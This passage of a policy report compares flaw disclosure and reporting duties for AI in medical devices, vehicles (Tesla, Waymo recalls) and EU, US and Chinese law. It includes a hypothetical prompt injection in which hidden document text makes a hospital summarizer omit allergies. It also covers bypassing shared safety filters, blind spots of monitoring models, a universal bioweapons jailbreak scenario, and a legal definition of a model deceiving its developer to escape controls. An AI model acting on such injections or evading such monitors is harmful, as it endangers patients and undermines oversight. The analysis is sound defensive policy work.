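The hospital flaw does three times as much harm, although it reaches about 3,300 times fewer people.

That order depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000, which is hard to estimate because such failures are rare. Suppose the flaw has not yet hurt any patient, and the engineers think the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is then about 45,000 days, so the hospital flaw still ranks first. The engineers then test the product on 3,000 simulated patients and see no failures. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, there would have been only a 5 per cent probability of seeing none, so 1 in 100,000 now looks much more likely. The expected loss falls to about 5,200 days, and the chatbot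 flaw ranks first.

The chatbot's flaw may also have a rare severe form. If there is a one in five chance that its bad advice also kills one user in 10 million, or 30 people, at a loss of perhaps 15,000 days each, the chatbot's expected loss rises by 90,000 days and exceeds even the original estimate for the hospital. The engineers therefore can't rank the two flaws by the number of users or the hospital setting alone. Testing on 3,000 simulated patients takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong decision could do, so they should probably test before they rank.

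### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes manufacturers plan for vulnerabilities before they sell a medical device. The duty took effect on 29 March 2023 under section 524B of the federal law on drugs and devices, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity*. It covers "cyber devices", which the trade magazine 24x7 describes as devices that include software validated, installed or authorised by the maker, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack.

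None of these conditions concerns AI or the number of patients. The law covers a model that reads scans inside a networked device as it would any other software, and the same duties apply to a device used in 40 hospitals as to one used in 4,000.

When the AI system is a medical device, U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires its maker to submit a plan to find and address vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time", and the plan must include coordinated disclosure. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, also titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the maker must also release patches on a regular cycle for known vulnerabilities and immediately for the most dangerous ones. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA expects a full cybersecurity management plan, which covers how the maker will disclose vulnerabilities. The current guidance, FDA (2026), replaced a June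 2025 version with changes that DLA Piper (2026) describes as minor.

For specific deadlines, makers have to use older, nonbinding guidance, the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). Under this guidance, the maker should assess whether a vulnerability leaves an *uncontrolled* risk, meaning an unacceptable chance of harm to patients despite existing protections. If it does, the maker should fix it promptly and normally has to report it to the FDA. But according to the National Law Review, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the reporting rule if nobody has died or suffered serious harm, and the maker tells its customers within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability and fixes it within 60. The maker must also belong to an organisation that shares such warnings across the industry, and send it the same notices.

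Under the FDA's approach, a hospital may hear of a vulnerability a month before the fix exists, whereas in ordinary coordinated disclosure most customers hear nothing until the patch is ready. The early warning makes sense because the hospital can act on it, for example by taking a pump off the network and having nurses set the dose by hand.

#### Validating a changed model

The National Law Review notes that the maker must also validate the change within the 60 days. Validation is likely to be the hard part when the device contains AI, because retraining a model to resist an attack may also change its results on unrelated scans.

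Suppose the old version catches 95 per cent of tumours. The maker needs scans of about 1,000 confirmed tumours to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the new version catches only 93 per cent. It needs about 1,000 more for each type of tumour or group of patients it wants to check separately. A filter does not change the validated model, but it can delay a diagnosis if it wrongly blocks a scan.

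The FDA can also approve a range of future changes in advance, together with the tests the maker will run on them. The maker can then retrain the model within that range without a new application, but an urgent repair for an unforeseen attack may well fall outside it.

### Vehicles

A US carmaker must recall vehicles once it decides, or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) determines, that they have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The law sets no minimum number of vehicles or injuries. NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to a fuller engineering analysis if the problem looks real. Most makers agree to a recall before the agency orders one. If the defect is in software, the owner may not have to take the car in for the repair.

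#### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver keeps watch. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It had analysed 956 crashes when it closed the case, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It excluded about half of them for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. Of the other 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Fourteen people died in 13 crashes.

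NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it and did too little to keep them attentive. This is a safety defect because it hurts people in ordinary use, without anyone attacking the cars.

Tesla did not accept the analysis, but on 5 December 2023 it agreed to recall 2,031,220 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The remedy was a software update that would make warnings more prominent, add checks on the driver's attention, and eventually suspend Autosteer, the steering feature, for drivers who kept ignoring the warnings. Tesla planned to start sending the update over the air around 12 December, 28 months after the investigation opened.

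About 90 per cent of the cars had the remedy by the first quarterly count in 2024, and nearly 99 per cent had it by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That left 23,728 cars without it.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes another inquiry, opened in April 2024 to examine whether the update worked, after 20 crashes in updated cars and worrying results in the agency's own preliminary tests. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars could be consistent with a large improvement, so the tests and the opt-in are better reasons for doubt than the crash count. NHTSA has since widened a separate investigation, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

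#### Waymo's driverless taxis

Alphabet's Waymo runs a fleet several hundred times smaller than the one Tesla recalled, yet it filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Details of the two November recalls come from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Details of the others come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026).

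| Defect | Vehicles | Restriction before a fix | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off too early near stopped school buses | 3,067 | None listed | Installed 5–17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits by place and weather from 20 April 2026 | In development at filing |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway limits from 19 May 2026 | Installed 16–29 June 2026 |
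| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway trips from November 2026 | In development in late November |
| Misreading police directions at junctions | 4,488 | None listed | Completed 6 November 2026 |

All five are safety defects. In the flood case, a single empty car drove into the water, and Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day, 16 days before it filed the recall. Waymo could do this because it owns every car, whereas Tesla had sold its cars to about two million owners.

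Waymo took longer to fix how its cars drive on freeways. On 18 May 2026, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and had updated every affected car by the end of June, but eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November. California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), and Waymo stopped freeway trips in other states too. No one was hurt. The people most at risk were road workers, who would not be included in a count of Waymo's passengers.

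Taking a system out of use also has risks. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that were true on freeways, passengers who switched to ordinary taxis would be in more danger. But the figure is Waymo's own, and an average over all driving is weak evidence of how safe a car is when it has just entered a construction zone.

The school-bus recall illustrates why a changed model needs fresh tests. Waymo's cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses. A routine release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the feature then made some of them pull away while a school bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo spotted a case on 22 September and finished installing a fix eight weeks later. A year after that, NHTSA began asking whether the fix had worked, because most incidents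 had happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

#### How fleet size enters

NHTSA uses the size of a fleet as evidence of how often something probably happens. When it opened its school-bus investigation after one incident, it reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened already because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. A fault that occurs once in 500,000 miles would occur four times a week in a fleet that size, but only about once every six months in a fleet a hundredth as large, where a single incident may be the only warning.

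Recalls can also cover vulnerabilities. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep. They had told the company about the flaw months earlier, and they left out part of the method when they published.

### When three organisations share responsibility

Waymo develops, owns and operates its system, so it can restrict the cars itself when it learns of a flaw. When a general-purpose model is part of a medical product, the model's developer, the product's maker and the hospital that operates the product are usually three separate organisations.

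Suppose a company builds an assistant on a hosted model, and a hospital uses it to summarise patients' records for doctors. A researcher tells the model's developer that hidden text in a document can make the model leave facts out of a summary. The developer may treat this as a minor prompt injection because it doesn't know that one customer's summaries include drug allergies. The company that built the assistant knows this but hasn't been told about the report. The hospital is the last to learn of the flaw, although it could tell its doctors to check allergies in the original record.

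If the developer takes 60 days to pass on the report and the maker then takes the 30 days in the FDA's guidance, the hospital learns of the vulnerability on day 90. The maker has still met the guidance, because its 30 days started when it learned of the vulnerability. Section 524B imposes duties on the company that applies to sell the device, so what the developer owes the maker depends largely on their contract. A useful contract would require the developer to pass on safety-related flaws within days, announce changes to the model in advance, and keep the old version running until the maker has validated the new one.

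Doctors may also be the first to notice a problem. If a doctor sees that a summary has left out an allergy, the hospital can tell the maker, which must then work out whether its own instructions or the model caused the omission. The maker can't inspect a hosted model, and the model's developer may have changed it since the error. The hospital can help by recording the input, the output and the time.

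Until a fix arrives, the hospital can switch the feature off, stop the assistant from reading outside documents, use it only where a mistake would do little damage, or have someone check every result.

Checking the system's output prevents less harm than it seems to. In the dosing example, the flaw harms 90 patients a year if nobody checks the doses. That falls to nine if nurses catch 90 per cent of the wrong doses, but only to 45 if weeks of correct suggestions make them less careful and they catch half. The Autopilot crashes are a reason to expect the higher figure unless the hospital makes the check hard to skip, for instance by having nurses work out the dose before they see the model's answer.

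#### Shared filters and monitoring models

Many companies may rely on the same safety filter, or on the same model to monitor what an agent does. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions and a filter stops 99 per cent of those answers, so that one gets through per million questions. If someone finds a way past the filter, the risk can rise a hundredfold in every product that uses it. A ranking by user numbers might omit the filter because it has no users of its own.

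Ordinary medical software has had similar problems. Earlier FDA guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, mentions URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of vulnerabilities in widely used components. These vulnerabilities raised safety concerns across a broad range of devices and medical specialties, and each manufacturer had to find out whether its products contained the affected components.

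A broken monitor is also hard to notice, because its log is empty whether it missed every problem or there were none to catch. Operators can test it by occasionally feeding it known bad cases. They should also ask which model it uses, because a monitor that shares a model with the system it watches may overlook the same mistakes.

### Warning operators before the public

When failure can injure people, operators can often reduce the danger fastest, so there is a good case for telling them before the public and before a fix exists. Anthropic has a related rule for bugs it finds in other people's software. When a bug affects many projects, the company aims to notify all affected parties, and give every maintainer the information and support to respond, before it publishes.

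Warning many operators is risky if the warning explains how to carry out the attack. If each of 300 hospitals has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 99.8 per cent. The notice to hospitals should therefore contain only what the maker could tolerate becoming public: the product, the possible harm and the feature to switch off. It can leave out the attack method, which the maker's engineers need but ward managers don't.

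Repairs may also take longer. A power station may be able to update its control software safely only during a planned shutdown, and some device updates need a visit from a technician. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic will agree a timetable with vendors for flaws in hard-to-deploy software, such as that used in critical infrastructure. Without this allowance, Anthropic's deadlines could clash with the FDA's. If Anthropic found a critical bug in an infusion pump, the maker could fix it on day 60 and still follow the FDA's guidance, but under its standard policy Anthropic would publish on day 30, or on day 44 with an extension.

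Giving the maker more time to fix a defect is easier to justify when operators have already reduced the danger. A defect in how Waymo's cars handle flooded roads matters much less once the cars avoid roads that may flood, so Waymo could take weeks over the final remedy. If the operator can't switch off the affected feature or check its output, people remain exposed every extra week, and the maker should have to explain why it needs the time.

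### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain during the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of that crash. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

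Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than injuries. If the dosing product suggests a dangerous dose to 1 patient in 1,000, it does so 90 times a year across its 300 hospitals. An average hospital sees one case about every three years, and if a nurse catches it, everyone may assume it was bad luck. Pooled reports would show seven or eight cases a month, compared with less than one a year if the true rate were 1 in 100,000. A few months of reports could therefore settle the uncertainty that earlier changed the order of the two flaws, without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

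The Waymo recalls over school buses and freeway lanes already work somewhat like this, since the company and its regulators acted on events without injuries. But Waymo records what its cars do, and drivers and police see them on public roads. In a hospital, the only witness may be a nurse who corrected a wrong number on a screen. She is more likely to report the error if the report goes to someone who can't discipline her or use it in a lawsuit.

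### What patients and drivers should hear

A long embargo hides a danger from the people it may hurt, so they can't choose to protect themselves. This objection is strongest for safety defects, where secrecy protects almost nobody. A driver who learns that Autopilot makes it easy to stop paying attention can pay more attention. The school district in Austin, Texas, was able to ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times because it knew of 19 cases in which the cars had passed stopped school buses (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Regulators and companies should normally publish defects as soon as they are reasonably sure of them.

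The case for delaying disclosure is stronger with vulnerabilities, partly because a frightened patient may do something more dangerous than keeping the device. In 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers that someone nearby could have reprogrammed by radio. Doctors could install an update during a visit, but it had an estimated 0.003 per cent chance of stopping the pacemaker altogether, so it would stop about 14 devices if every patient had it. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by an attacker and advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution, since surgery has its own risks. Patients who had heard of the flaw a year earlier, with no update and no advice, would have gained little from knowing.

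That argument supports a short delay while doctors prepare an answer, but only if somebody is protecting the patient in the meantime. It doesn't apply to someone who uses an insulin pump at home or drives her own car, because she operates the system herself. She should get the same warning as a hospital on the same day, without the attack method, and with clear instructions on what to switch off and what to use instead.

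## Which laws tie reporting duties to reach, and which to danger?

A company's duty to report a flaw usually starts once somebody has been hurt or an attacker has used the flaw, and almost no law bases that duty on how many people use the product. A serious jailbreak that an outsider reports before anyone has misused it may therefore create no duty to tell the authorities. The EU does count users when it decides which AI models and platforms need closer supervision, and the EU, California and New York use computing power to identify models that might be dangerous.

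### Laws that count users

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market or society. Under Article 51 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), a model gets this label if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To decide this, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII, two of which concern users. One is the number of registered end users, with no threshold. The other is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

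Passing 10,000 business users satisfies only one criterion on the list. The developer has no extra duties until the Commission makes a decision, and it doesn't have to tell the Commission when it passes that number.

The number of business customers is also a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. Suppose one model has 9,000 business customers that each serve 5,000 people, and another has 11,000 that each have 20 staff. The first model reaches up to 45 million people and the second up to 220,000, but only the second meets the presumption.

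*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes counting people instead. Every company that offers models to enough users, whether or not it built them, would report each month how many people had sent each model more than a minimum number of requests. The authorities would add up the figures for each model, and reach might start to matter at millions of users. The study rejects downloads as a substitute. It also rejects surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

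The proposed count leaves out people who are affected by a model but never use it, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. That is reasonable for a legal threshold, but it excludes people such as job applicants whom a model screens.

Röttger and colleagues are mainly worried about bias. A popular chatbot that slants its answers on politics or repeats stereotypes could gradually shift what a whole society believes. They argue that reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe but is almost certainly causing harm already. This harm occurs in ordinary use, so counting users makes sense here.

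The law is unclear on whether the Commission could give a model the systemic-risk label for its reach alone. According to a recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law), a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact due to its reach. But the binding definition describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The developer of a popular model without such capabilities could use that definition to challenge the label.

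The EU's Digital Services Act has a simpler threshold. The Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the risks its service poses to society every year and pay for independent audits. Platforms have to publish their user numbers every six months, which gives the Commission an initial figure to check against the threshold. These duties don't include reporting newly found flaws.

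The European Parliament and Council's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), connects the two laws. Under it, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. If such a system is also high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Reach therefore affects who receives the report, but not whether the provider has to make one.

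### Laws that measure the model or its developer

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. This duty can apply before the model has any users, which makes sense if the main worry is misuse by a few people. The 2026 amendments did not change the threshold.

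California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. Revenue gives some indication of popularity when a company sells access to a chatbot, but a company that gives away an open-weight model could reach millions of people and earn very little.

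A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold and below the American ones, regardless of how many people use it.

### Duties that begin with harm or exploitation

A developer that meets these thresholds still doesn't have to report every flaw. The table lists what triggers the duty to report under each law, with China's much broader rule for comparison.

| Law | What starts the duty | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline for the first report | Must users be told? | Applies from |
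|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | Not under this article | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Not under this article | 2 August 2026, but see below |
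| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Active exploitation or a severe security incident | Manufacturers, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | Yes | 11 September 2026 |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No | 1 January 2026 |
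| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Large frontier developers, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | 1 January 2027 |
| China's 2021 rules | Any vulnerability | Makers of network products, to the industry ministry | 2 days | Yes, if they need to act | 1 September 2021 |

#### The AI Act

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

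Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the article. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

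Article 73 of the AI Act probably has little to apply to until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. The Act's remaining provisions, including Article 73, generally began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

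#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting platform on the day this duty began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround. The national team that receives the report passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available.

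The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may tell them instead, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024). Users may learn of an exploited flaw before a fix exists.

The reporting deadline is the same for a program with 200 users as for one with 200 million. The article uses the number of users only to decide where a report goes. A manufacturer with no office, representative, importer or distributor in the EU reports to the EU country where it has the most users.

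According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, manufacturers have to report exploitation even in products they no longer support, and a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period. An outsider's report could presumably start it too, but only if it gave the manufacturer good evidence of an attack.

### A serious jailbreak that nobody has used

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets five popular chatbots to give detailed help with biological weapons. She reports it to all five developers, and none finds any sign that anyone has misused it.

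A jailbreak that hasn't led to any harm is not a serious incident under the AI Act, so developers don't have to report it as one. Article 55 still requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, which gives them a legal reason to fix the jailbreak.

The Code of Practice comes closer. For each model, signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been seriously undermined. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well give them such grounds. But the developer makes this judgement itself, and might decide that a quick fix has left the explanation intact.

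The CRA requires a report only if a malicious actor has used the flaw, so even a severe prompt injection could go unreported. A recital adds that vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing "should not be subject to mandatory notification". Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by EchoLeak, so a similar case would probably not require a report today. A chatbot available only through a website may also fall outside the law, which covers online services mainly when a product such as an app depends on them.

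SB 53 defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*: unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The researcher's jailbreak is none of these. California also accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but the same definition applies.

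New York's legislature passed a broader reporting rule in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act covered critical failures of a model's technical controls if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a severe jailbreak might have qualified. Later amendments brought the law's definitions close to California's.

The strongest exception is in the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, a provider can break the ban without intending such output if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the Omnibus, these safeguards should include correcting "observed or reported misuse", such as ways around the safeguards. An outsider who reports such a jailbreak may therefore oblige the provider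 to act before any victim comes forward, although the provider doesn't have to tell the authorities.

The CRA also lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily. The EU platform won't accept these reports until a later phase, according to Help Net Security.

Requiring reports only after an incident is practical because officials can usually tell whether someone has died or an attacker has broken in, whereas they would need experts to tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one. Popular chatbots may attract thousands of reports a week, and a duty to pass on all of them would overwhelm an agency. A law could instead cover only universal jailbreaks that give dangerous help people can't get elsewhere. That would include the researcher's finding and exclude nearly everything else, but someone other than the developer would have to check the developer's ratings.

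### Should companies have to tell governments before a fix exists?

Early reports let governments warn hospitals and power companies that would otherwise hear nothing until a patch is released. Officials can also notice when several companies describe the same attack. And a company can't keep quiet to protect its reputation.

The main objection to reporting duties is that all the reports end up in one place. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, calls the EU's collection an "extraordinary target". Governments may also want to exploit the reported flaws, since many have agencies that break into foreign computers.

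Both fears have some basis. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a Windows vulnerability secret for years and used it for spying. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's attack tool in April 2017, criminals and states used it in attacks around the world, including the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had found the flaw itself, but a store of flaws that companies had to report could leak in the same way.

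#### China's rules

China's 2021 rules require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Finders generally can't publish before a fix is available, and they can't share details of an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker. The rules were written for hardware and software, so it is unclear whether they cover jailbreaks.

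In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. China's industry ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shared reports with bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules were probably one reason hackers linked to the Chinese state were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits that explanation, but the hackers were also improving for other reasons, and outsiders can't see which reported flaws the state later used.

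#### The fight over the Cyber Resilience Act

In October 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the reporting rule in the draft CRA. They warned that the rule would give dozens of government agencies access to a real-time list of unpatched flaws. They wanted the EU to ban agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attacks, delay the deadline until a workaround or fix existed, and exempt good-faith research.

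Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but exempted good-faith research. They also let the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on. A later regulation allows this delay because of the nature of the information, doubts about whether the recipient can keep it secure, or a breach or failure of the platform. Article 14 does not ban using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

The letter's argument about intelligence use was stronger than its argument about leaks. The 24-hour warning doesn't have to explain the flaw, and the 72-hour notice has to give only the "general nature" of the flaw and the attack. Someone who stole these reports would learn promising places to look, but not a working method of attack. The missing detail is less of a safeguard now that language models can do more of the work of finding that method.

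The EU also requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already using, which makes its rule easier to defend than China's. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a report lets defenders prevent 30 per cent of a flaw's expected harm, but a leak of the report multiplies the remaining harm. If attackers are already using the flaw, a leak might multiply that harm by five, and the report does more good than harm as long as the chance of a leak is below about 11 per cent. If nobody has used the flaw, a leak might multiply the harm by 100, and the chance of a leak has to be below about 0.4 per cent.

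The benefit may be smaller still for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because hospitals and power companies can't patch the model themselves. A government could test whether other developers' models have the same weakness, or strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target. For most other purposes, it needs to know only which models are affected, how serious the answers are and when the developer expects to fix them. A compulsory report could leave out the method, so a leak would reveal much less. Government testers could instead examine the method on the developer's premises.

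### What the US federal government has arranged

The main federal arrangement of 2026 is a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced AI models can hack, and it isn't known to give outsiders a way to report jailbreaks. It stems from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June (Coleman, *Coleman's AI Policy Update*, 2026), and the White House finished it in August (The Next Web, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Developers would give the government early access to advanced models, and agencies would assess them with a classified set of tests (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

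Semafor reported that the government wants the most powerful models 30 days before release and doesn't plan to publish the details. The request depends on a model's capability and applies before the model has any public users. It is uncertain how voluntary the tests are. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 79* notes that the government has already used other powers to restrict leading models, including the export controls on Fable 5. It also cites a WIRED report that the White House may extend the framework to open-weight models.

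When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the government quick notice of significant jailbreaks, but that promise binds only Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS during the suspension, proposed a permanent process. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. The response could then range from an ordinary fix to cutting off public access.

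CNAS would rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long conversations and agents' tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The last criterion is the number of potential attackers rather than the number of people who use the model.

CNAS's choice of the NSA is harder to defend. The agency has the expertise to judge a hacking jailbreak, but it also has reason to use one for spying or attacks. CAISI could receive the reports alone and ask the NSA for help with particular cases, under a rule that forbids the NSA to use what it learns for either purpose. CNAS also wants the process to authorise public disclosure. If that meant finders needed the government's permission to publish, a slow agency could keep a jailbreak secret long after every developer had fixed it.
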